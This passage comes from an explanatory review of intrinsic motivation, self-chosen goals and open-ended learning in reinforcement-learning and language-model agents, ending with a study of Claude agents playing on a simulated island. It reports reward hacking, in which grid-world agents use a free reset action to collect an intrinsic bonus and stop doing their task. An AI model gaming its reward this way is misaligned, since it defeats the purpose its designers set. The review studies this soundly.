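| 1 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 10, 80, 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 | 45, 45, 10 |
| 3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 | 38, 52, 10 |
| 4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 | 33, 33, 33 |

The robot first spends most of its time on pouring. Its skill with the cup then declines without practice, so it returns to the cup. By the last stage, its skills are no longer changing, so it has no reason to prefer one goal over another and needs new goals to keep learning.

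A simpler rule is to practise goals that the agent reaches about half the time. This would also steer the robot away from the sky. But if one of its goals were to toss a coin and get heads, the rule would keep it tossing coins forever, a trap much like the noisy television. Choosing goals by learning progress largely avoids this. For agents that adapt quickly to new tasks, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress in how well the agent does after adapting, but leaves testing this to future work.

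Measuring an agent's progress is hard when it has thousands of goals. Testing it regularly on every goal takes too long, and recording results only for the goals it attempts leaves most goals without an estimate. Designers often sort the goals into groups, but this requires them to know in advance which goals are alike. Gaven and colleagues instead trained a small language model to predict the agent's success from a goal's description, so practising one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals. The system estimates progress by comparing the current predictions with those of an older copy of the model.

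The researchers tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world where an agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Some goals are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to get plants. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible, and only 0.1 per cent, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. Within 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category of possible goals without relying on people to group the goals.

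An agent whose goals people had grouped in advance learned faster than one using MAGELLAN, because all the impossible goals were already in one group that it could ignore, but MAGELLAN needs less of this human help. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method with human-made groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

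### Ice and steam in a text world

In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied the whole loop in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a house with fairly realistic physics. They kept the agent in the kitchen, where it had about 800 valid actions at each step. A goal was a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent reached it if the phrase appeared in the description of the room. The hardest goals involved freezing or boiling water, which the agent had to obtain first. An agent acting at random never reached any of these hardest goals in 800,000 steps.

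After each attempt, a program that the researchers call a social peer relabelled the attempt with whichever of 14 goals the agent had reached. The agent could then choose those goals for itself. The researchers trained several versions of the agent, ten times each, and scored them on the 14 goals.

| Version of the agent | Score on all goals | Score on hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random among goals it has discovered | 71.9 | 50.5 |
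| Also takes random actions after an attempt and sometimes pursues a second goal | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| Also prefers goals it reaches about half the time | 87.3 | 76.4 |
| Receives the 14 goals plus 100 nonsense goals | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Receives the 14 goals but no relabelling | 4.2 | 0 |
| Relabels attempts with everything it achieved | 0 | 0 |

Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty therefore added about 10 points to the overall score, and the extra exploration added about 6. The scores on hard goals varied widely, so the overall scores are more reliable.

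The nonsense goals, such as obtaining a substance with a made-up name, did little harm because the agent still did varied things while pursuing them, and relabelling turned some of the results into useful training examples. Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that a goal doesn't have to be achievable as long as pursuing it leads to interesting outcomes.

The last version of the agent had no list restricting what counted as a goal. It discovered about 50,000 goals, many of them trivial arrangements such as containers inside other containers, and the few attempts that had reached one of the 14 goals were lost among the rest. It scored zero, but it may still have learned something, since the researchers tested only their own goals and stopped its training halfway. The successful agents, however, relied on someone else's judgement of which achievements were worth repeating.

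### What counts as open-ended

An agent can choose its own goals and still run out of things to learn, as the household robot did. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish choosing goals from open-ended learning in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any point in time, it will still produce something the observer regards as new. A goal-conditioned learning problem is open-ended if such a process generates its goals, and an agent is open-ended if it uses those goals.

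This rules out any finite set of goals, because the number of different goals must grow without limit. Little-Zoo's 25,000 goals and the kitchen's 14 do not qualify, however long the agent practises. An agent that switches forever between the same few behaviours does not qualify either.

The definition of open-endedness doesn't require the agent to produce its own goals. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent autotelic if its goals come entirely from within, extrinsic if they come from outside, and teachable if other agents can influence the goals it generates. An agent is open-ended if its teacher never runs out of new goals to assign, but an autotelic agent isn't open-ended if it always chooses from the same list.

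The definition also includes some dull cases. An agent could count to 10, then to 11, and so on forever. A robot could aim for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum without reaching it. Whether the robot's goals stay new depends on the observer. If its maximum speed is 10 km/h and the observer rounds to the nearest 0.1 km/h, the observer can distinguish only 101 speeds and will eventually stop seeing new ones.

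Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude such cases. The observer can demand that new goals be *interestingly* new, or the agent can be required to keep finding new goal spaces as well as new goals within them. A small example would be moving from target speeds to target positions. They acknowledge that new goal spaces could be trivial too. In their view, the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't require the agent to get better at anything, so an agent could set itself new goals forever and fail at all of them.

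Any test of whether an agent is open-ended has to extrapolate, because we can only observe the agent for a finite time. Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting the number of different goals the agent has discovered or mastered over time. If the curve levels off, the agent isn't open-ended. If it keeps rising, even slowly, the agent may be open-ended, but the curve could still level off later, even after rising for a million steps.

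### Goals written by language models

Language models can propose goals that aren't on any list. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that curiosity rewards apply to individual actions, whereas a language model can state a whole task in a sentence. Voyager, an earlier agent that played Minecraft, generated its goals this way, using what *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes as a prompted automatic curriculum. But it relied on people to connect its plans to actions in the game, through software that ran to 13,000 lines of code for agents like Voyager.

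*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) reduced this dependence by having a language model write each goal as a short program with a test for success and a list of prerequisites. A program for crafting a stone pickaxe, for example, checks whether the agent has wood, has stone and is near a crafting table. If the agent has no stone, the program switches to the existing one for mining stone, which may in turn switch to one for making a wooden pickaxe. A separate network learns to carry out the actions, using only rewards from these programs.

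New goals go through two filters. A language model first checks whether the program is correct, learnable and different from existing ones. A copy of the agent then practises the goal, and the system keeps it only if the success rate rises by at least 0.05. This rise measures learning progress, which here determines which goals exist as well as which ones the agent practises.

In Craftax-Classic, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft, the median performance of these agents was six times that of agents trained with earlier methods. They were the only ones to craft iron tools and mine diamonds. In AI2-THOR, a simulated household, they had a median success rate of 66.7 per cent over 98 achievements, compared with zero for both earlier methods. In a longer test, the system discovered about 90 skills on average, and its agents matched agents trained on the game's own rewards. The supply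 of skills was far from unlimited, and people had defined the achievements used for scoring, but the results show that a language model can find goals people consider meaningful without receiving a target task.

Like several earlier projects, this one relies on language models to judge what is new and worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models choose goals as people do. The 175 human participants each completed 144 rounds. In each round, they chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained hints about others. Nobody told them there would be a test at the end, and they got no extra reward for learning the recipes.

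The people explored and learned gradually, each in quite different ways. Five language models played a text version 50 times each. Most either found one recipe and kept making it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were very similar. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as the students in the original study, helped only a little.

The models were from 2025, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main test, so newer models may do better. The finding doesn't undermine CODE-SHARP's results, because that system explicitly prompts for novelty and checks each proposal by having an agent practise it. It is a reason to include such checks rather than assume that a language model will explore as a curious person would.

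### How much the agent chooses

For each of these systems, we can ask who determined the possible goals, the test for success and the rule for choosing the next goal.

| System | Possible goals | Test for success | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Péré and colleagues' arm | Learned from images the researchers supplied | Distance from the target in the learned space | Random |
| Teodorescu and colleagues' best kitchen agent | Phrases on the researchers' list | The phrase appears in the room's description | Intermediate difficulty |
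| MAGELLAN | Instructions and scenes the researchers supplied | Part of the simulation | Learning progress |
| CODE-SHARP | Programs a language model writes, guided by categories the researchers supplied | Written by the language model | Random, favouring rare opportunities |

In every system, the designers make some of these choices and supply all the rules for choosing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, found that fully autonomous discovery remains rare and that even exploratory systems typically need people to define progress. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for gaps in its skills and decides what to practise, but it does this in response to a fixed prompt sent every six minutes.

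*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design choices that fix the *content* of a robot's behaviour from those that fix only its *form*. The rule "Practise whatever you are improving at" fixes only the form, because the designer can't tell from it what the robot will practise. The list of 14 phrases in the kitchen fixes much of the content. CODE-SHARP leaves more of the content open, since its designers didn't write the individual goals. Even so, *Acceptable Misalignment* describes an open-ended robot as having an assigned "meta-task" of learning as much as possible, and holds that only full, human autonomy includes setting final goals.

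That standard may be too strict. An agent that chose its own rule for selecting goals would need another rule to make that choice, which leads to the same regress that Moreno-Bote and colleagues tried to stop with a single objective. People don't choose what makes them curious either, but we still say they choose their hobbies. So an agent can have its own goals even if it selects them by a fixed rule.

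These agents' aims are still partly fixed. Teodorescu and colleagues define the quantity their agent maximises as its expected success, with later success counting for less, summed over all the goals it has discovered. The goals in the sum change as the agent learns, but it always maximises the sum. The agents set their own goals in the sense of targets, but if any function to maximise counts as a goal, they have had a fixed one from the start.

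### Steering self-set goals with a purpose

A robot that is free to choose its goals may spend its time on skills nobody needs, and some of its goals may go against its users' wishes. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose giving such robots a *purpose*, which is what the designer or user wants from them. The robot stores the purpose as an internal "desire", such as having fruit sorted into containers, that applies in any setting. Designers can build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot can learn others from its users. It then has to find goals that satisfy the desire in its current surroundings. To sort fruit, it might put bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another.

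The robot may form a desire that doesn't match the purpose, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the purpose–desire alignment problem. Or it may have the right desire but choose a goal that doesn't fulfil it, which they call the purpose–goal grounding problem.

In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tried a simple way to focus a robot's open-ended learning on a user's purpose, using a simulated arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. The arm could already explore unfamiliar situations and practise recreating images from its memory. A user could say, for example, "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model then picked out the relevant objects, and the arm started near one of them. It received its usual reward for exploring, plus equally weighted rewards for coming within 15 cm of a relevant object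 and for lifting one by at least 5 cm.

The researchers tested the arm on 24 goals that it hadn't known about during training. With a purpose, it did better than two versions that explored without one at tasks involving the relevant cube. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other versions hadn't begun to learn, but it lost some ability with the other cube.

Each version with a purpose had only three training runs. The reward for lifting probably also helped the arm put cubes in boxes, so the benefit didn't come only from knowing which cube mattered. But the arm also got better at pushing the cube, which earned no reward of its own. The purpose narrowed what the arm practised without specifying each task, but left it less skilled with everything the user hadn't mentioned.

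## How intrinsically motivated agents differ from goal-driven ones

A task reward narrows what an agent does, much as the user's purpose narrowed what the simulated arm practised. Even in a world with only two rooms, an agent with such a reward behaves differently from an intrinsically motivated one.

### Two rooms

An agent starts in a corridor and can go left or right. The left room has only one action, staying put, and gives a reward of 1 at every step. The right room, the hub, gives no reward but has four actions, all of which lead back to the hub. The discount factor is 0.9.

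For a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 on arrival. The agent arrives one step after choosing left, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right is worth 0, so the agent always goes left.

A path-entropy agent, here with no weight on transition entropy, values a room only for the choices it offers. Choosing evenly among four actions gives ln 4 = 1.39 nats per step, so the hub is worth ln 4/0.1 = 13.86. The left room is worth 0 because it offers only one action. Going right is worth 0.9 × 13.86 = 12.48. The best policy weights each direction by the exponential of its value, which is 1 for left and 4⁹ = 262,144 for right, so the agent goes left with probability 1 in 262,145. Once in the hub, it picks among the four actions at random forever.

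The path-entropy agent's first move is almost as predictable as the reward maximiser's. Tossing a coin in the corridor would have given it 0.69 nats at once, but half the time it would have lost the hub. The two agents differ much more in what could change their minds:

| Change | Reward maximiser | Path-entropy agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes left | Goes right, except 1 time in 262,145 |
| The reward on the left disappears | Has no preference | Same as before |
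| The reward on the left rises to 1,000 | Goes left | Same as before |
| The hub loses three of its four actions | Goes left | Goes each way half the time |
| The left room gains four more actions that lead back to it | Goes left | Goes left 88 per cent of the time |

The table assumes that both agents know about the change. A reward maximiser that has to find out by experience can get stuck. Suppose it uses Q-learning, a standard method that corrects an estimate after every step, and each correction covers a tenth of the error. After the reward disappears, its estimate for the left room shrinks by 1 per cent per step, from 10 to 9.9 to 9.8. The estimate never reaches 0, so an agent that always follows the higher estimate will keep going left whenever someone returns it to the corridor. The path-entropy agent avoids this problem because its calculation never included the reward.

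Other intrinsic objectives would not send an agent to the hub. All four actions there have the same result, so one-step empowerment is zero in both rooms. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would soon predict both rooms perfectly and have no reason to prefer either. We can therefore predict little about what an intrinsically motivated agent will do until we know which intrinsic reward it has.

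Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use similar pairs of rooms to show that a path-entropy agent may choose a room with few available actions but reliable food over one with more actions where it could starve.

### The simulated ant

Moreno-Bote and colleagues show the same contrast in a four-legged agent, the "ant". When its reward was proportional to its speed to the right, its behaviour narrowed over time to running right. When it maximised path entropy, it walked, turned, spun and jumped. In both cases the attempt ended if the ant's torso touched the ground.

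This comparison is a little unfair to reward maximisation, because there are few good ways to earn a reward for speed in one direction. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran a fairer test with a similar four-legged robot. Their reward maximiser received 1 point for every time step until it fell or jumped too high, so any behaviour that avoided both earned the maximum reward. They also added enough random actions to match its average survival time to that of the path-entropy robot. The reward maximiser still spent long periods going nowhere, while the path-entropy robot travelled much further.

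Behaviour can therefore become narrow even when the reward doesn't specify one way of moving. Once the robot has found a safe way to earn its point, trying another can't increase its reward.

Like the simpler path-entropy agents, this robot could be single-minded. When its energy was limited and food was some distance away, it went directly to the food and only then made random excursions.

### Learning can stop while behaviour stays varied

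Reward maximisers become repetitive because every MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A path-entropy agent's optimal policy stays random wherever it has a choice. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that this policy is also unique and fixed, so in the hub each action has a probability of ¼ on every visit. Both kinds of agent can therefore finish learning in a small, unchanging world.

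Agents that seek novelty or learning progress get smaller rewards as they learn. Baldassarre points out that this can make learning harder, because what is worth doing keeps changing.

The theory predicts that behaviour stays varied after learning, and researchers can test this on animals. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues cite mice that still make occasional random choices in simple two-option tasks after long training, and adult male birds whose learned songs vary more when they sing alone than when they are courting. The birds fit the theory well, since they seem to reduce the variation when the performance matters. But a reward maximiser might also sing variably when nothing depends on the song, or keep testing alternatives in case the world has changed. These findings therefore count more against the simplest form of reward maximisation, in which the animal fully knows its world, than against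 reward maximisation in general.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also use Buridan's donkey as an objection to reward maximisation. The donkey is equally hungry and thirsty, stands exactly halfway between hay and water, and starves because it can't decide. The objection is weak because a reward maximiser would choose hay or water over starving, though its reward doesn't determine which. A path-entropy agent in the same position would have a definite policy of choosing each half the time.

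### When circumstances change

Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a dishwashing robot to show how a fixed reward can become outdated. Its designers must decide how much delicate glasses, heavy pots, noise and energy use should each count in the reward. The robot then moves to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses. The designers would now prefer a different reward, but it may be too late to change it.

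A robot that kept learning could still adapt its movements to the canteen's plates, but it couldn't revise the weights its designers had chosen. A path-entropy robot has no such weights, but it also has no reason to wash the dishes.

A path-entropy agent's response to an unreliable environment also depends on the weight it gives to transition entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had an agent balance a pole on a cart, and made its pushes sometimes fail on the right half of the track. With no weight on transition entropy, the agent spent less time on the right as failures became more common. With a positive weight, it was drawn to the right half, most strongly at an intermediate failure rate, and this could shorten its life considerably.

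### Learning that pays off later

Intrinsic motivation can be useful for tasks that nobody has set yet. Baldassarre observes that hunger benefits an animal as soon as it eats, while curiosity benefits it only when it uses what it has learned. This makes curiosity hard to evaluate. One solution, used in the REAL robotics competition, is to divide an agent's life into two phases. A simulated arm first plays with objects without any goal or reward. The organisers then ask it to recreate particular arrangements of the objects.

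Singh and colleagues built such a delay into one of their simulations. An agent lived for 20,000 steps on a small grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. Neither box contained food for the first 10,000 steps. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that led the agent to eat the most over its lifetime.

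The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so a hungry agent did best by opening boxes, even empty ones. The agent played with the boxes throughout the first half of its life and already knew how to reach and open them when the food appeared. It ate more than an agent given the best reward that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

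This is a clear example of play that becomes useful later, but it was useful because the researchers had selected the reward using lives in which food eventually appeared. Path entropy is not selected this way. In the two-room world, the path-entropy agent would behave in varied ways but enter the left room only about once in 262,145 starts. If someone later asked it to collect the reward there, it would probably know nothing about the room.

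### What variety costs

The most obvious drawback of an intrinsic objective is the reward the agent gives up, which is 9 in the two-room example. An intrinsic objective can also make the agent somewhat less safe. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid with two food sources, the active inference agent outlived the path-entropy agent at its strictest settings.

That experiment weakens the idea that only path entropy makes an agent vary its behaviour when it is safe to do so. The active inference agent also acted more randomly when it was well fed than when it was short of energy. But it travelled between the two sources less often than the path-entropy agent at every setting the researchers tried.

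The amount of computation an agent needs depends on its intrinsic objective. A program for the path-entropy agent had to find the value of about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and beliefs about the food, but a program for a reward maximiser that tracked the same things would have to evaluate the same combinations. Empowerment takes more computation, because a program has to calculate it separately for each combination and consider every sequence of actions. Path entropy can even save some work because, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note, the agent has to learn only how its actions change the world and has no external reward to learn about.

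### A bonus that serves a task

Most designers who use intrinsic rewards want the agent to do a particular task, so they add the two together:

total reward = task reward + w × intrinsic reward

The weight w determines how much the intrinsic reward counts. If we add action entropy to the reward in the two-room world, going left is still worth 9 and going right is worth 12.48w. With w = 0.5, the best policy goes left 99.6 per cent of the time. With w = 1, it goes left only 3 per cent of the time. At that weight, the agent mostly pursues a bonus meant to help it explore instead of doing the task. Novelty bonuses are less likely to cause this permanently, because they usually fade.

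These hybrids use curiosity as a means to reward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* emphasises that this is the reverse of the maximum occupancy principle.

Designers can also let a program search for the bonus that helps most. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this for agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The agents had four artificial needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close something. Relieving a need could earn a bonus on top of the task reward. The search tried 240 combinations of how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how quickly it returned. It selected those that helped agents learn two training tasks.

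The researcher then tested one of the selected bonuses on a task not used in the search. Agents with this bonus learned better than agents with only the task reward or with a novelty bonus, so the benefit transferred. But only 4 of 20 agents with this bonus solved the new task, whereas all 20 did with an older bonus that was hand-designed using knowledge of the task and rewarded picking up keys and opening the locked door.

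Metoyer also tested agents that could reset all their needs to zero with a free action, which earned the whole available bonus at once. On one of the training tasks, the average success rate over the course of training fell from 83 to 14 per cent. The search had chosen the bonus only because it helped with the tasks, but the bonus itself didn't refer to them, and an agent doesn't automatically pursue the purpose for which its designer included a reward.

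### Is an intrinsic objective a fixed goal?

Several researchers who build path-entropy agents describe the objective as if it were a fixed goal. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define an objective as "unique and immutable", and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that the goal of behaviour is to occupy future paths. This could be wrong as a theory of animal behaviour, but we can check an artificial agent's program, where the formula for path entropy stays the same however much the agent learns.

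The reward function also comes from outside the agent. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that an engineer supplies it in artificial intelligence, while biologists ultimately attribute an animal's motivation to evolution.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) simulated this outer process. The agent gained fitness at every step when it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every function that outperformed the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and a much larger one was worse than none.

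This experiment supports the view that a reward can be a fixed goal that serves someone or something else's purpose. It also shows that an agent's goal can differ from that purpose, even when its reward is derived from it. The agent avoided thirst because its reward penalised thirst, even though the measure of fitness did not include water.

The three main reasons to deny that an intrinsic objective is a goal are that it specifies no end state, the agent never completes it, and its rewards change as the agent learns. Comparing several agents shows how strongly each reason supports this conclusion.

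| Agent | Is there an end state? | Can it run out of things to gain? | Does the same action in the same state always earn the same reward? | Does the formula or rule stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that must reach a summit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ant rewarded for speed to the right | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ant that maximises path entropy | No | No, while it stays up | No | Yes |
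| Agent rewarded for learning progress | No | Yes, in a small enough world | No | Yes |
| Agent that picks its own targets | Yes, for each target | Yes, if it masters them all | Only while it keeps the same target | Usually |

An ant rewarded for running to the right has no destination and is never finished, so lacking an end state or never finishing doesn't distinguish intrinsic objectives from ordinary rewards. Some intrinsically motivated agents can even finish, such as one that seeks learning progress in a world it can master.

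The intrinsic rewards in the table differ from the ordinary ones only in that they depend on the learner, and even this difference depends partly on how we describe the agent. For the agent that turns left nine times in ten at a fork, the reward for a left turn changes with those odds. But we could describe the same behaviour by saying that the agent's action is to choose the odds. Choosing 90:10 then always gives 0.47 bits and choosing 50:50 always gives 1 bit, so the reward for each action is fixed, like an ordinary reward.

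We can mostly settle the dispute by specifying what has to be fixed. If a fixed goal has to be an outcome, path-entropy and curiosity agents don't have one, but neither does the running ant. If an unchanging reward function is enough, all of them have a fixed goal. The second usage is more informative here because the objective rules out some behaviour. Knowing that an agent maximises path entropy lets us predict that it will go right at the start of the two-room world. We couldn't predict this if "goal" meant any function that happened to fit its behaviour.

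An observer who knew nothing about the agent's design might still see no goal in its behavior in the hub, where its random moves would get a MEG score of zero.

### Where the regress of goals stops

Moreno-Bote and colleagues rely on a single objective to stop the regress in which every goal needs a higher goal to select it. The objective is always active, so nothing has to select it.

The argument shows that an agent can't choose every goal for the sake of a further goal, but not that the regress has to stop at an objective. In drive theory, an animal acts on its strongest need. Suppose its thirst is at 0.7 and its hunger at 0.6. It drinks until its thirst is at 0.2, and then it looks for food. Evolution could have built a mechanism that compares the two needs, and the animal can act on the result without having a goal of satisfying its strongest need.

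A single objective has a different advantage. It puts all the animal's needs on one scale. If food is close and water is far away, a path-entropy agent can work out which trip leaves it with more possible futures. Competing drives can handle such cases only if their relative strengths are already well tuned. This gives engineers a good reason to use a single objective, but it is weak evidence that animals have one.

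### Whose goal is it?

An agent's objective might not be its own, even if it never changes. Enactive theories of mind hold that organisms understand the world by acting in it, and they trace an organism's standards of success to its need to keep itself going. Barandiaran and colleagues' account of the bacterium is similar. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026), co-written by the Richard Sutton who proposed the reward hypothesis, applies this idea to machines.

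Rafiee and Sutton separate an agent's ability to judge how well it is doing from the source of the standard it uses. A heating controller can measure how far the room is from a set temperature. A reinforcement learner can go further and judge a whole course of action by its eventual results, but in both cases someone else supplied the standard. Rafiee and Sutton think that rewards for curiosity and goals discovered from experience make the standards less rigid, but that no machine yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

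One reply is that evolution shaped bacteria's metabolism, so an outside origin doesn't by itself make a goal someone else's. The enactive view has a better argument, based on what happens when an agent fails. A bacterium that stops feeding falls apart, whereas a simulated ant that falls over reaches a terminal state only because a programmer decided that falling would end the attempt. The programmer could also replace path entropy with a reward for running to the right without affecting how well the ant's body works.

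A robot with a battery is closer to the bacterium, because a flat battery stops it from acting. But the robot doesn't rebuild its own parts, and Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine should mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in practice. Their objection is therefore compatible with the view that a path-entropy robot has a fixed goal. They deny that the goal is the robot's own, because the designers decided what the robot would keep itself charged for.

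## What language-model agents do without a task

Most of the agents described so far have a formula for reward or a rule for choosing goals. A language model left running without a task has neither, and since its training is over, nothing rewards it for what it does next. Some of these systems stop or repeat themselves, as we would expect if acting required a reward or an assigned goal. But *Is this machine playing?*, which MIT researchers published in October 2026, describes agents that had no task on a simulated island and spent thirty hours building, climbing and inventing games.

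### Thirteen agents on an island

The researchers ran Claude Code, a programming assistant, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 and connected it to a simulated body on an island. Each of the thirteen agents, all named Eko, received a text description of everything on the island and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights. The tallest platform, the Spire, was too high to reach with a simple jump. The designers had also hidden a feature for the agents to find: new cubes appear if the rock hits something with enough force.

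Each session started with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, a program sent it the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the program returned the island to its original state and restarted the agent's session, so the agent lost everything except its own files, which included a log of events and notes on facts and techniques. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received an instruction to update these files.

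The agents stayed active partly because of the resets. Without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. Even with resets, some agents idled by answering each of several reminders in a row with just a full stop.

A file called SOUL.md also gave each agent a personality. It opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," and described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and loving exploration. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) quotes the project's leader, Nathan Cloos, as saying that the team wanted as few constraints as possible. The island fits that description fairly well, but the file comes close to telling the agents to explore.

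The agents began in identical conditions but behaved quite differently. Agent 9 reached the Spire in its second hour and discovered the rock trick in its third. It then made extra cubes and spelled its name with 31, including the original twelve. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop, bowled the rock at ten cubes, and spent many hours laying out stars, spirals and constellations. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, one of them only in the last hour. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. It drew on the ground with cubes in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list of past drawings and choosing something new, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

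### Four signs of play

Tahar treated animal play as evidence of inventiveness. *Is this machine playing?* uses a longer list of features from theories of play: players invent rules and challenges, return to activities with variations, treat things as something they are not, and pursue goals for their own sake.

The agents' logs contain clear examples of each. Agent 1 built a structure it called a cathedral, put eight cubes around it, and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. It also started throwing and catching one block, and worked up to juggling several objects over the following sessions. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a block in the sea. According to Wright, it built a memorial from four blocks, walked to each in turn and stood in the middle for the rest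 of the session.

Near the end of one session, agent 1 noticed 25 blocks that its rock throws had scattered across a plain. Because the reset would soon remove them, it took a last walk through what it called an accidental stone forest, although the walk gave it nothing it could use later.

To compare models, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read the records of three runs at a time, with the models' names removed, and rate episodes from 0 to 100 on each of the four features. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 agents reached a total score about five times that of agents running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sonnet 4.5 agents scored in between. A separate catalogue, also compiled by a model, lists 682 episodes from 23 thirty-hour runs. The Opus agents averaged 38 episodes per run, compared with 22 for agents running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 15 for those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only one of the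 five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground.

The judge could count only movements and changes to objects, so an agent could not earn points just by saying it was playing. But the judge could use the agent's words to interpret those movements. Walking to four blocks and then standing still looks like a ritual mainly because the agent described it as one, so a model that narrates more vividly may seem more playful.

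Models can also disagree widely when they judge each other. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, had six models rate the same agents' histories for signs of conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for the same history ranged from 1 to 9 in some cases, and the average correlation between judges was 0.23. The ratings from the island depend heavily on one judge, although we would expect judges to agree more about play because it is easier to observe than experience.

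*AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (RFID世界网, 2026), a Chinese reprint of an article by Amit Katwala in MIT Technology Review, reports mixed views from researchers who study play in animals and children. Gordon Burghardt, whose criteria for animal play the study had used, thought the behaviour met some of them. Eunice Yiu, who studies exploration in children and AI, wanted evidence about the agents' thinking and motivation as well as their behaviour, because they could simply be following the prompt and imitating people. Cloos accepted that it could all be role-play, but pointed out that the agents also learned from it.

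### What the agents learned

To test this, the researchers gave each experienced agent one hour and a specific goal on a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same goals to thirteen new agents with the same model and instructions but empty memory files.

| Goal | New agents | Agents with 30 hours' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 |
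| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 3.5 on average | 10.3 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | More than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar results | Similar results, but two agents built only four blocks high, less than any new agent |

The experienced agents were clearly better at two or three of the goals. For the towers, a difference as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. But the researchers compared thirty hours of experience with none, so the test doesn't show that playing taught the agents more than thirty hours of assigned practice would have.

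Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent has to use the rock to make more cubes before it can build a third. One new agent built two towers and declared that it had met the goal with the maximum possible. Believing the task was finished, it began trying things it hadn't done yet. It found an extra cube near the rock, worked out where it had come from and went on to build five towers.

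The experienced agents' model weights hadn't changed, so whatever they had learned had to be in their files. To check this, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's notes and log, then compared the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour attempts at each goal.

With the rock trick deleted from its files, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its results on the other three goals didn't change. This is strong evidence that this text gave the agent a specific skill. However, the evidence comes from a few selected agents, and the five attempts all tested the same history.

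Notes can also preserve mistakes, because an agent that chooses its own activities can easily avoid the ones that would show it was wrong. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent built taller towers. Agent 12 had marked as verified that jumping lifted it by only 0.02 units, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing, though other agents climbed by jumping all the time. Agent 12's drawings may therefore be due as much to a false belief as to a preference for drawing.

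### A throw the designers hadn't planned

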